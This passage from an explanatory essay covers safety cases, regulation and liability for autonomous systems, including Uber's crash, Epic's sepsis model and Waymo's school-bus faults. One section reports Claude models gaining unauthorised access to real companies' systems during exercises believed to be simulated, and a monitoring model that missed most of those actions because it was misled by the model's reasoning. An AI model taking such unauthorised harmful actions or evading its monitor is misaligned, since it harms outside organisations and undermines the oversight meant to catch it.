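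The software predicted where something would go partly from what kind of thing it was. It generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to carry on along the lane, but it had no such default for a pedestrian away from a crossing. It could still predict from a pedestrian's movements that she would cross, provided that it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one:

| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path |
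|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

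Whenever the software changed its label for a woman walking across the road, it stopped using its record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still or travelling along the next lane.

When the software finally placed Herzberg fully in the car's path, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime, but the driver was looking down towards her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had first detected her about 110 metres away and could have stopped in less than 50 metres at the hardest braking the software allowed.

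The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. According to an investigators' report quoted by Fortune (2019), the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A rule about jaywalkers would not have been enough, since the software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. Driving examiners don't need to ask whether learners know that people also cross away from crossings. But if Uber's engineers had written down the assumption that people cross only at crossings, a reviewer would almost certainly have challenged it.

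### The Epic Sepsis Model, 2021

Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released its sepsis warning model in 2018. A common measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model at their own hospital and measured 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, with 922,754 cases in all, and found a similar value of 0.65.

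Hospitals that installed the model had assumed that their patients, and their ways of recording and treating sepsis, were similar enough to those at Epic's sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that one reason this may have been false is that the model used antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Doctors usually prescribe antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so a warning that follows the prescription gives them little new information, and its timing depends on that hospital's prescribing habits. Wong and colleagues also point out that the developers had not evaluated the model against clinical signs of sepsis.

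Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. It did better than the original everywhere, but the results still varied:

| Health system | Accuracy measure | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
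|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. The last column also depends on how common sepsis is. At MetroHealth, about 18 visits in 1,000 involved sepsis. The model flagged about 11 of these, along with 39 of the other 982, so roughly one flag in five was right. In Oregon, 64 visits in 1,000 involved sepsis. With the same accuracy as at MetroHealth, the model would have flagged 38 of these and 37 of the rest, so about half its flags would have been right. The chance that an alert is right can therefore differ between hospitals even if the model works equally well in both.

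Measured accuracy also depends on which scores researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version in 31,951 hospital stays. The accuracy measure was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. A nurse looking at a score doesn't know whether it will be the patient's highest, so the lower figure may be closer to her task.

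### Robotaxis and school buses, since 2025

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too soon. In one case in Austin, a pupil was crossing the street at the time.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and moved off to clear the road. The false assumption was that a bus driver always wants other vehicles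 to move aside, but the driver needs them to stay where they are while children are boarding.

When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it noted that Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by that July. NHTSA thought similar incidents had likely happened before, whereas Waymo dates the fault to the August release. If Waymo is right, those 100 million miles provide no evidence about the fault, because they were driven before the old features and the new predictions were used together. Crash statistics wouldn't have revealed the fault either, since none of the cars hit anyone.

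Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025 and announced a recall in December, but the incidents continued. The NTSB describes one from January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers break this rule too, but a single software release introduced the problem in all the affected Waymo cars.

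Talk 1370, an Austin radio station, reports that the NTSB added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's update was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Austin's schools have recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six.

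Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because schools were closed for part of that time and a citation depends on a person or camera catching the violation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

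### Keeping a machine where the evidence applies

The quickest remedy is often to narrow the operating domain, which a company can do before it fully understands a fault. In 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Waymo had no permanent solution yet, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. When cars entered closed construction zones on motorways, Waymo restricted motorway driving until it could update the software to detect such zones, according to the recall notice published by NHTSA.

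An operating limit works only if someone or something notices when the machine has crossed it. Uber's software would not engage away from a mapped route, but Uber relied on the safety driver to follow the weather limits. Software can easily check a vehicle's position against a map, but detecting that people are behaving in a way its designers never considered is much harder.

Habli and colleagues describe *runtime monitors*, which check a component while it runs and can switch to a simpler alternative if it performs badly. For example, a monitor could block a command that would make a drone turn too sharply. Monitoring a component that recognises people is harder, because no one is there to supply the right answer. A monitor can instead measure how much each image differs from the training data, since models tend to make more mistakes on unusual images.

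Engineers can also find out beforehand which conditions make a system perform worse. In tests that Habli and colleagues describe, researchers gradually added haze, blur or changes in contrast to pictures until several models failed. The models got worse at different rates, and the best one in light haze was not always the best in thick haze. Tests like these can help engineers replace a vague limit such as "no thick fog" with a figure.

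Once a machine has left its domain, it needs a response that is safe even if a person's help is imperfect. Uber's car depended on a driver who was not watching. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available again and changed its own software to keep an object's history when its label changed. It also programmed the car to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable.

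In Austin, the Waymo car was fairly safe once it had stopped, but one wrong answer from a remote assistant was enough to start it moving again. A stricter design could keep the car stopped for as long as its sensors detected a school bus's stop arm, regardless of the assistant's answer. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily, and designers would still have to make sure it did not block an ambulance.

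Hospitals can reduce the risk of moving software between hospitals by validating it locally. A hospital can run a sepsis model in the background for several months without showing staff the scores, then compare the scores with patients' outcomes before choosing a threshold and turning on the alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend local validation and ways to silence repeated alerts.

Local validation should cover how people work as well as the model's accuracy. Habli and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where the written procedure requires a prescription before a nurse gives a drug through a drip. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to start at once and write the prescription later. Software that required an electronic prescription first would match the procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

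### Testing that continues after approval

European regulators traditionally control vehicles through *type approval*, in which an authority approves one model and the maker may then sell identical copies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) extended this system to fully automated vehicles. The regulation originally applied only to small production runs, as the lawyer Brian Wong notes in *EU Type Approval for Automated Driving Systems*. According to kvynlim's *EU ADS Type Approval* (2026), a privately written guide, a 2026 amendment has begun to lift that limit for automated valet parking.

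Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that laboratory tests cannot establish how such vehicles will behave in real traffic, and that the regulation responds with three changes to the old system:

- Approval covers driving only within a stated operating domain.
- Testers judge how the whole vehicle behaves in chosen scenarios, instead of examining how each component works.
- Testing moves onto the road and continues as surveillance after the vehicle goes on sale.

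Eriksson thinks there is no longer a clear boundary between testing a vehicle and using it. Its safety remains uncertain after approval, and regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the vehicles while the public become subjects in an experiment on the road.

The school-bus fault, though American, fits this description well. By Waymo's account, it arrived with an update to cars already in service, so no test before their launch could have found it. Continued testing isn't necessarily a defect, since states also learn about new drivers after licensing them and use graduated licences to limit the harm in the meantime. The comparison is weaker on scale, because a novice's bad habit affects one car and Waymo's fault affected about 3,000. Surveillance is a much better safeguard if a maker tries each update on a few cars before sending it to the rest.

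### The BIG argument for general-purpose models

All these remedies depend on somebody having stated what the machine is for, which the developer of a general-purpose model often can't do.

The York engineers' answer is the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Habli and colleagues set it out in 2025 as a safety case with three connected levels:

1. **Ethics:** who benefits from the system, who bears its risks, and whether the trade-offs are fair.
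2. **The system in use:** what could go wrong in this particular setting, and what would happen outside it. This level follows SACE.
3. **The model:** evidence about the AI itself. AMLAS supplies the method for a model with one purpose. For a general-purpose model, the evidence includes tests of its capabilities and of the safeguards against misuse.

Suppose a hospital wants to use one model both to write discharge letters and to answer patients' questions. In both safety cases, it could use the developer's tests of how often the model invents facts, but it would need a separate argument about each use. A made-up dose in a letter might mislead a family doctor. When a patient mentions chest pain, a factually correct answer could still be fatal if it failed to say that they need emergency care.

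The levels have to connect, because a hazard in use may require a change to the model. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a single-purpose model for treating sepsis. Clinicians know that a sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can seriously harm a patient. The researchers found such changes in 35% of the model's recommendations, compared with 3% of clinicians' decisions for the same patients. After they changed the training to penalise large changes in dose, the figure fell to 8%, still more than twice the clinicians' rate. A test of the model's general medical knowledge might not have revealed the problem.

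A hospital that rents a general-purpose model usually cannot retrain it this way, but it can restrict what the model does, add checks around it, or ask the developer for changes. Habli and colleagues concede that designing for safety from the start may be one of the hardest aims with the most advanced models. They also call for case studies of real systems, since their paper mainly supplies a structure for the argument.

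### Safety cases about capabilities

Developers have concentrated instead on whether a model could cause a catastrophe, whoever uses it and wherever. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed an influential structure for these cases, defining a catastrophe as damage on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. For a dangerous capability, a developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model can be relied on not to cause one, or that a credible AI adviser supports the judgement that it is safe.

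An argument about a model's dangerous capabilities still depends partly on context. One such capability is helping a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. Habli and colleagues point out that harm would also require a person with bad intentions and access to the necessary resources. A description of this capability therefore covers some of the model's surroundings as well as the model itself.

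Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this work for borrowing the name of the safety case while leaving out much of the method. They object mainly that the work concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests before release are only part of the evidence. A developer who mainly reports that tests found nothing alarming has not made an equivalent argument.

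Feakins and colleagues also find too little analysis of which hazards matter and how they could arise. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They want developers to show how they controlled each hazard during training, at release and in use. To limit a model's ability to help with biological weapons, for instance, a developer might filter the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and monitor what users ask. Their sample case is only an outline, with "X%" in place of results.

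Developers can reply that they cannot foresee every use, and that some behaviour would be dangerous whatever the use. A model that behaved well only during tests would weaken the evidence for every hospital and bank that relied on it. Waiting for each customer to discover this would be wasteful, and the discovery might come too late. Habli, who co-wrote the criticism, accepts much of this reply in the BIG paper. He and his colleagues want developers to show with high confidence that models do not hide their behaviour or undermine oversight, and then to assess safety for each use.

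An argument that a model lacks some ability can also carry over unusually well to new settings. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, nobody needs to know where it will be used. But testers have to try hard enough to bring out any hidden ability, and customers may later add tools that the testers did not have. The reply is therefore a good reason to write a capability-based safety case, but not a reason to leave out the cases for particular uses. It also doesn't answer the complaint about development.

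### When a simulation turned out to be real

Evidence from tests can depend on a false assumption about the surroundings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises built by one outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

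In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents it found as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. It later decided that it had inferred too much about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers reran parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept taking harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

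Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It could not find a single cause, but it suspects that training contributed. Many of its training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may tend to assume it is in a simulation when the evidence is mixed. That assumption was usually correct in training, but it was false and dangerous on the open internet.

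A decision Anthropic made while training Mythos 5 supports Feakins and colleagues' complaint. Anthropic had trained one version on some impossible tasks, where the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. It released a version without that training, partly because staff found the released version more usable, and now considers this a mistake. A safety case that started with the finished model could easily have omitted that decision.

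Anthropic's tests before release had not covered an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. In a later reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the reconstruction was a simulation, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that it was one.

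The false premise also weakened a safeguard. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, an AI model that reads records of Claude's actions, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated too. When researchers removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

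A much simpler check would have been to try to reach the internet from the test environment before each exercise. Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a test if a model unexpectedly gets online.

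## How safe a machine must be compared with a person

Even if a company could predict exactly how many people its robotaxis would hurt next year, a regulator would still have to decide whether that number was low enough. Safety cases, licences and crash records don't answer this question. SACE doesn't define "sufficiently safe", Utah set no pass mark for Doctronic's software, and a robotaxi's crash record doesn't show whether being safer than the average driver is enough.

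### Four standards

A regulator could require a machine to match or beat any of these:

- the average person doing the work today, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone
- a careful and competent person
- the risk that each affected group faces now, so that no group ends up worse off
- a fixed limit on residual risk, however well or badly people do

The same car can pass one of these and fail another. The invented figures below are serious injuries per 100 million miles in one city:

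| | People in vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drivers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Careful and competent drivers | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Car A | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Car B | 50 | 35 | 85 |

Both cars are safer than the average driver. Car A is also safer than the careful driver, but it injures more pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do now, so it fails a rule against making any group worse off. Car B makes the streets safer for both groups but is much less safe than the careful driver. Both cars would meet a fixed limit of 90 injuries, and neither would meet a limit of 50.

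The standards also require different evidence. A long enough crash record from comparable roads can show that a car is safer than the average driver. Showing that it protects each group takes a much longer record. Pedestrians make up a little under a fifth of American road deaths, so to show that it kills no more of them than human drivers do, a car would need more than five times as many miles as it would for deaths overall, or around 1.5 billion.

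Nobody knows the crash rate of careful drivers, because nobody records who was being careful during the miles that ended without a crash. It is probably much lower than the average, since about 30% of American road deaths happen in crashes that involve a drunk driver, and that figure leaves out other crashes that involve tired or distracted drivers. A fixed limit needs no data on human drivers once somebody has chosen it, but it doesn't become stricter if human driving becomes safer.

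### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law uses careful human drivers as a benchmark. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle drives itself safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and ministers must publish a statement of safety principles to help them judge this. Under section 2, the statement must aim to ensure that the safety of authorised vehicles is "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. Ministers can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

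The Department for Transport's draft, published in June 2026 in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles*, sets the minimum at "equivalent". The department considered asking for more, but it found no agreed definition of a higher standard and expected that requiring one would delay cars that could prevent deaths.

Most of the draft's ten principles describe how a self-driving vehicle should behave. It should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, act predictably and take particular care around people such as cyclists and children. A company could show this in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. Britain's driving test and vehicle approval agencies have adapted the driving examiner's assessment framework for automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, is considering a similar approach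 for cars that keep themselves in lane. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as careful drivers. This step from test performance to safety is doubtful for machines. A person who signals, keeps her distance and slows down near schools is very unlikely to lose track, every second or so, of which way a pedestrian is walking. Uber's software did lose track in this way, and observing good signalling would not have revealed the fault. British vehicles will also need separate technical approval. Under the new UN rules, this includes a safety case, which is more likely to expose such a fault.

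Some people asked the department for a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It declined, for good reasons. British trials will be too small for some years to produce statistically significant results, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Crash statistics also arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. Without a number, however, a company and a regulator could watch the same car and disagree about whether it was careful. In *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, which represents the transport technology industry, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

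The draft protects particular groups less strictly than the government first suggested. PACTS (2024), an advisory council on transport safety, reported plans for a principle that automated vehicles should not adversely affect vulnerable road users. Under the draft, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Car A would raise injuries to pedestrians and cyclists from 40 to 45 while cutting total injuries almost by half, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that increase is disproportionate. Elsewhere, the consultation paper states more strictly that better road safety overall should not come at any group's expense.

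The consultation closed in September. BIBA (2026), the British Insurance Brokers' Association, says the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027.

### The UN and EU rules

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The rules consist of a UN regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals and a global technical regulation that others, such as the United States, can use. The UN regulation requires a driving system's safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in the British consultation paper. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth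 of them object within six months.

Manufacturers will have to pass an audit of how they manage safety, show that their tests and simulations are credible, and report on their vehicles' performance after launch. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft global text. Regulators could ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests if the case did not convince them.

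The rules do not specify how a manufacturer should compare its system with a careful driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance treats that driver as a general concept, and each manufacturer must explain how it applies the concept. A manufacturer may assess the car's behaviour, use a reference driver, or do both, and neither method is presumed to be better. GlobalAutoRegs lists the guidance for possible adoption in March 2027.

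A reference driver can be a simple calculation. Suppose that a slower vehicle pulls in ahead and the driverless car is closing on it at 10 metres per second. The reference driver takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second per second:

- distance closed before braking: 10 × 1.2 = 12 metres
- distance closed while braking: 10² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 7 metres
- gap needed: about 19 metres

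If the other vehicle pulls in 25 metres ahead, the reference driver avoids a crash, so the machine must too. At 12 metres the reference driver crashes, so a machine that also crashes still meets the standard, even though one that reacted in 0.3 seconds would have stopped closing the gap in time. The result depends heavily on the reference driver's reaction time, so a manufacturer that chooses its own reference driver has some influence over how hard the test is.

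The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles mix several standards. The European Commission defines risk as unreasonable when the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. This definition combines the risks to all groups, so Car A would pass. A separate clause forbids ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside, but it covers how the car responds to an imminent collision, not how injuries are distributed over a year. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds it unclear how manufacturers should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

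A footnote in the EU rules also suggests a fixed limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of the American rate. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show that its cars meet this limit, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 34 years of driving day and night. The limit is only indicative, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

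Some of the required behaviour is much easier to test. At speeds up to 60 km/h, a car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, a brisk walking pace. The running child used to set the hospital shuttle's detection range was moving at about 11 km/h. For someone moving that fast, the car may aim to make an unavoidable collision less severe, provided the manufacturer can show this is safer.

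### The cost of waiting

A strict standard can lead to more deaths if it keeps a machine off the road while worse human drivers keep driving. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated the number of extra deaths by comparing allowing driverless cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

They ran a model of American road deaths through 500 possible futures. The futures differed in how quickly people bought the cars, how quickly the cars improved, how much people travelled and whether human driving became safer. The 10% policy saved more lives over the long term in every future, and over the short term in most of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples:

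| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Cars that are only 10% safer contribute little to this difference. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars had driven 80% of the miles that year, cars that were 10% safer would have saved about 3,000 people, and cars that were 90% safer about 27,000. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the assumption that an early start makes the cars improve and spread sooner. Kalra and Groves assumed this because driving software learns from experience, and small test fleets collect experience slowly.

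Waymo's history suggests that the delay may be shorter than 20 years. In their first few million driverless miles, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, without any sales to the public. If other developers can do the same, a strict standard would lead to far fewer additional deaths than in RAND's example. But Waymo is one company working in cities it has mapped in detail, and a regulator that demanded proof about deaths rather than injuries would have delayed even its cars much longer.

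The number of lives saved also depends on who stops driving. Suppose that nine drivers have 0.5 crashes each per decade and a tenth driver has 5.5, so the average is 1. A car that is 10% safer than average has 0.9:

| Who switches to the car | Crashes per decade among all ten |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| Everybody | 9 |
| Only the worst driver | 5.4 |
| Only the nine better drivers | 13.6 |

Cautious people may be the most eager to buy a car advertised as safe. If the car had to match the nine better drivers, with 0.5 crashes per decade, it could not make the roads more dangerous, whoever bought it. This is a good argument for Britain's standard over one based on the average driver.

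A 10% advantage would also be almost impossible to confirm. By the method Kalra and Paddock had used a year earlier, it would take about 22 billion miles of driving to show that a car with a death rate 10% below the human rate was safer at all. For a car with a tenth of the human death rate, 275 million miles would give a 74% chance of showing that it was safer. A regulator who accepted cars that seemed slightly safer than people would probably approve some that were more dangerous.

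Kalra thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She did not recommend the most permissive policy because she thought a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a driverless vehicle company and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

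### Reasons to ask for more

One argument for strictness is that driverless cars put people at risk who never chose to use them. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities people choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. But pedestrians don't choose to share the street with human drivers either, and they face less imposed risk if a driverless car replaces a more dangerous human driver. The argument is therefore strong against Car A, which makes occupants safer and pedestrians less safe, but weak against Car B. It is a better argument for a rule that protects each group than for a stricter limit on total risk.

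Machines also fail in ways that people don't. Cyclists learn to watch for a driver who is looking at her phone, but they have no experience of software that keeps changing how it classifies them. The British consultation paper accepts that automated vehicles may bring different risks, especially in traffic shared with people. If a new kind of failure is rare, it may be missing from the tests and crash records the regulator relies on, so the machine's true rate of harm could be higher than the estimate.

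A margin of safety can allow for that uncertainty. If a machine's true rate might be twice the estimate, the estimate must be no more than half the human rate for a regulator to be confident that the machine is no worse than a person. The margin can shrink as the evidence improves, so this argument supports a stricter standard only at the start.

Copies of the same software can also share a fault, as Waymo's cars did with school buses. A shared fault makes bad years worse even if the long-run average is good. Suppose human drivers in a country kill about 1,000 people every year. A fleet that replaced them might kill 400 in most years, but one year in 50 a faulty update might kill 5,000 more before anyone stopped it. The fleet would kill 500 people a year on average, half the human figure, yet many governments would hesitate to accept it. Releasing updates to a few cars at a time would address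 this danger more directly than lowering the limit on average deaths.

### How safe people want machines to be

In surveys, people say they want machines to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk. Each person judged either human-driven or self-driving vehicles, so nobody compared the two directly. The researchers estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for the same share of people to accept them. Half the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than current traffic risk.

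These answers were about hypothetical risks, and most people find it hard to tell one very small probability from another. The factor of 100 in particular may mean little more than "very safe".

In another 2019 study, the psychologist Michael Nees asked American drivers to rate their own safety and to say how safe a self-driving car should be. Most thought they were safer than the average driver. Most also wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would ride in one, buy one or allow them on public roads. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reached a similar result in 2021, in three studies with 4,566 people. They attributed it to people's inflated opinion of their own driving and a general distrust of algorithms, and found both biases hard to overcome.

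British evidence is less precise but supports the same conclusion. The consultation paper describes six public workshops in which people moderately supported using the careful and competent driver as a benchmark. They were more willing to accept this benchmark once they understood that it was higher than the standard of the average driver. The paper also cites a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that machines could meet the proposed one.

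Part of this preference is reasonable. Most drivers can be safer than average if a few are very dangerous. In the earlier example, nine of the ten drivers are safer than average, and changing to a car that was only average would double their risk. People also expect more from anyone they pay to carry them than from themselves, which is why an airline captain faces far stricter checks than a motorist. Passengers who expect a robotaxi to be safer than their own driving are treating it much as they would treat an airline.

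It is harder to defend banning a self-driving car on the grounds that its critics believe they drive more safely. The car might replace a drunk driver, and nobody has to buy one. People do seem to apply a double standard here, since they let eighteen-year-olds drive despite crash rates well above average.

Demanding that a machine be four or five times as safe as a person is easier to justify than demanding that it be 100 times as safe. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average driver, and the regulator's estimate of the machine's crash rate could be wrong by a factor of two, that estimate would have to be at most a quarter of the average rate to show that the machine is as safe as a careful driver. Waymo's injury record already meets that standard, but its cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether their record on deaths does too.

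## Who answers for harm and how trust is withdrawn

Some machines will fall short of a regulator's threshold after they enter service, whatever threshold it chooses. When people fail at dangerous work, they usually suffer the consequences themselves. A driver who injures a cyclist may be taken to court, pay higher insurance premiums, be banned from driving and feel guilty for years, and knowing this gives her a reason to take care.

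Few of the ways of holding people accountable work on a machine. Software has no money to lose and can't be shamed. Engineers can do something similar to disciplining a person by retraining a model or going back to an earlier version, and a regulator can withdraw a machine's permission to operate much as it would a person's. But blame and damages have to fall on a person or an organisation, and it isn't always clear which one.

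### Who is to blame

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and the car hit her too. In a statement carried by TipRanks, Cruise called this second impact unavoidable. But the car's software then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

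Burton and colleagues say that a *responsibility gap* arises when a machine causes harm and nobody meets the normal conditions for moral blame. They give two conditions, which both go back to Aristotle: a person must have had enough control over an action for it to reflect what she intended (the control condition), and she must have understood the action and its likely consequences (the epistemic condition). Autonomy makes both harder to meet, because the machine makes the decision and even experts may be unable to explain it.

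Engineers decided that the driverless Cruise car should pull out of traffic after some collisions. None of them decided that it should move with a woman beneath it, and they could hardly have predicted the exact sequence of events that night. But a human driver who has just hit someone knows to find out where that person is before moving, and a good hazard analysis would have identified the same need. Burton and colleagues note that negligent ignorance is no excuse, so it seems fair to blame Cruise as a company. Blaming any one engineer is much harder, since different people probably worked on the pull-over rule, the collision software and the tests.

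Burton and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap during design with *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A team that includes experienced drivers, and perhaps lawyers, judges how the machine should behave in difficult scenarios. It compares these judgements with its principles and with what is technically possible, then revises whichever seems least defensible until all three fit together. At Cruise, "clear the road after a crash" would have conflicted with "don't move until you know where the injured person is". Settling the conflict beforehand would have given the company more control over its cars' behaviour, and less excuse if they behaved differently. The method can't help with faults that appear only after the design is finished.

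### Who pays

A court can order compensation without deciding who deserves moral blame. Suppose a hospital porter carelessly knocks over a visitor with a linen trolley. In English law, the porter has committed the tort (civil wrong) of negligence, and the hospital must also pay because the porter was doing its work. Under this rule, called *vicarious liability*, the visitor doesn't have to prove that the hospital itself did anything wrong.

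If the hospital replaces the porter with a robot, it can't be vicariously liable for harm the robot causes, because a robot is not a legal person and can't commit a tort. Burton and colleagues call this the *liability gap*. The victim may have to bear a loss that an employer would have paid for if an employee had caused it. She can still sue the hospital for carelessness in choosing or maintaining the robot, but a hospital that followed the maker's instructions probably wasn't careless.

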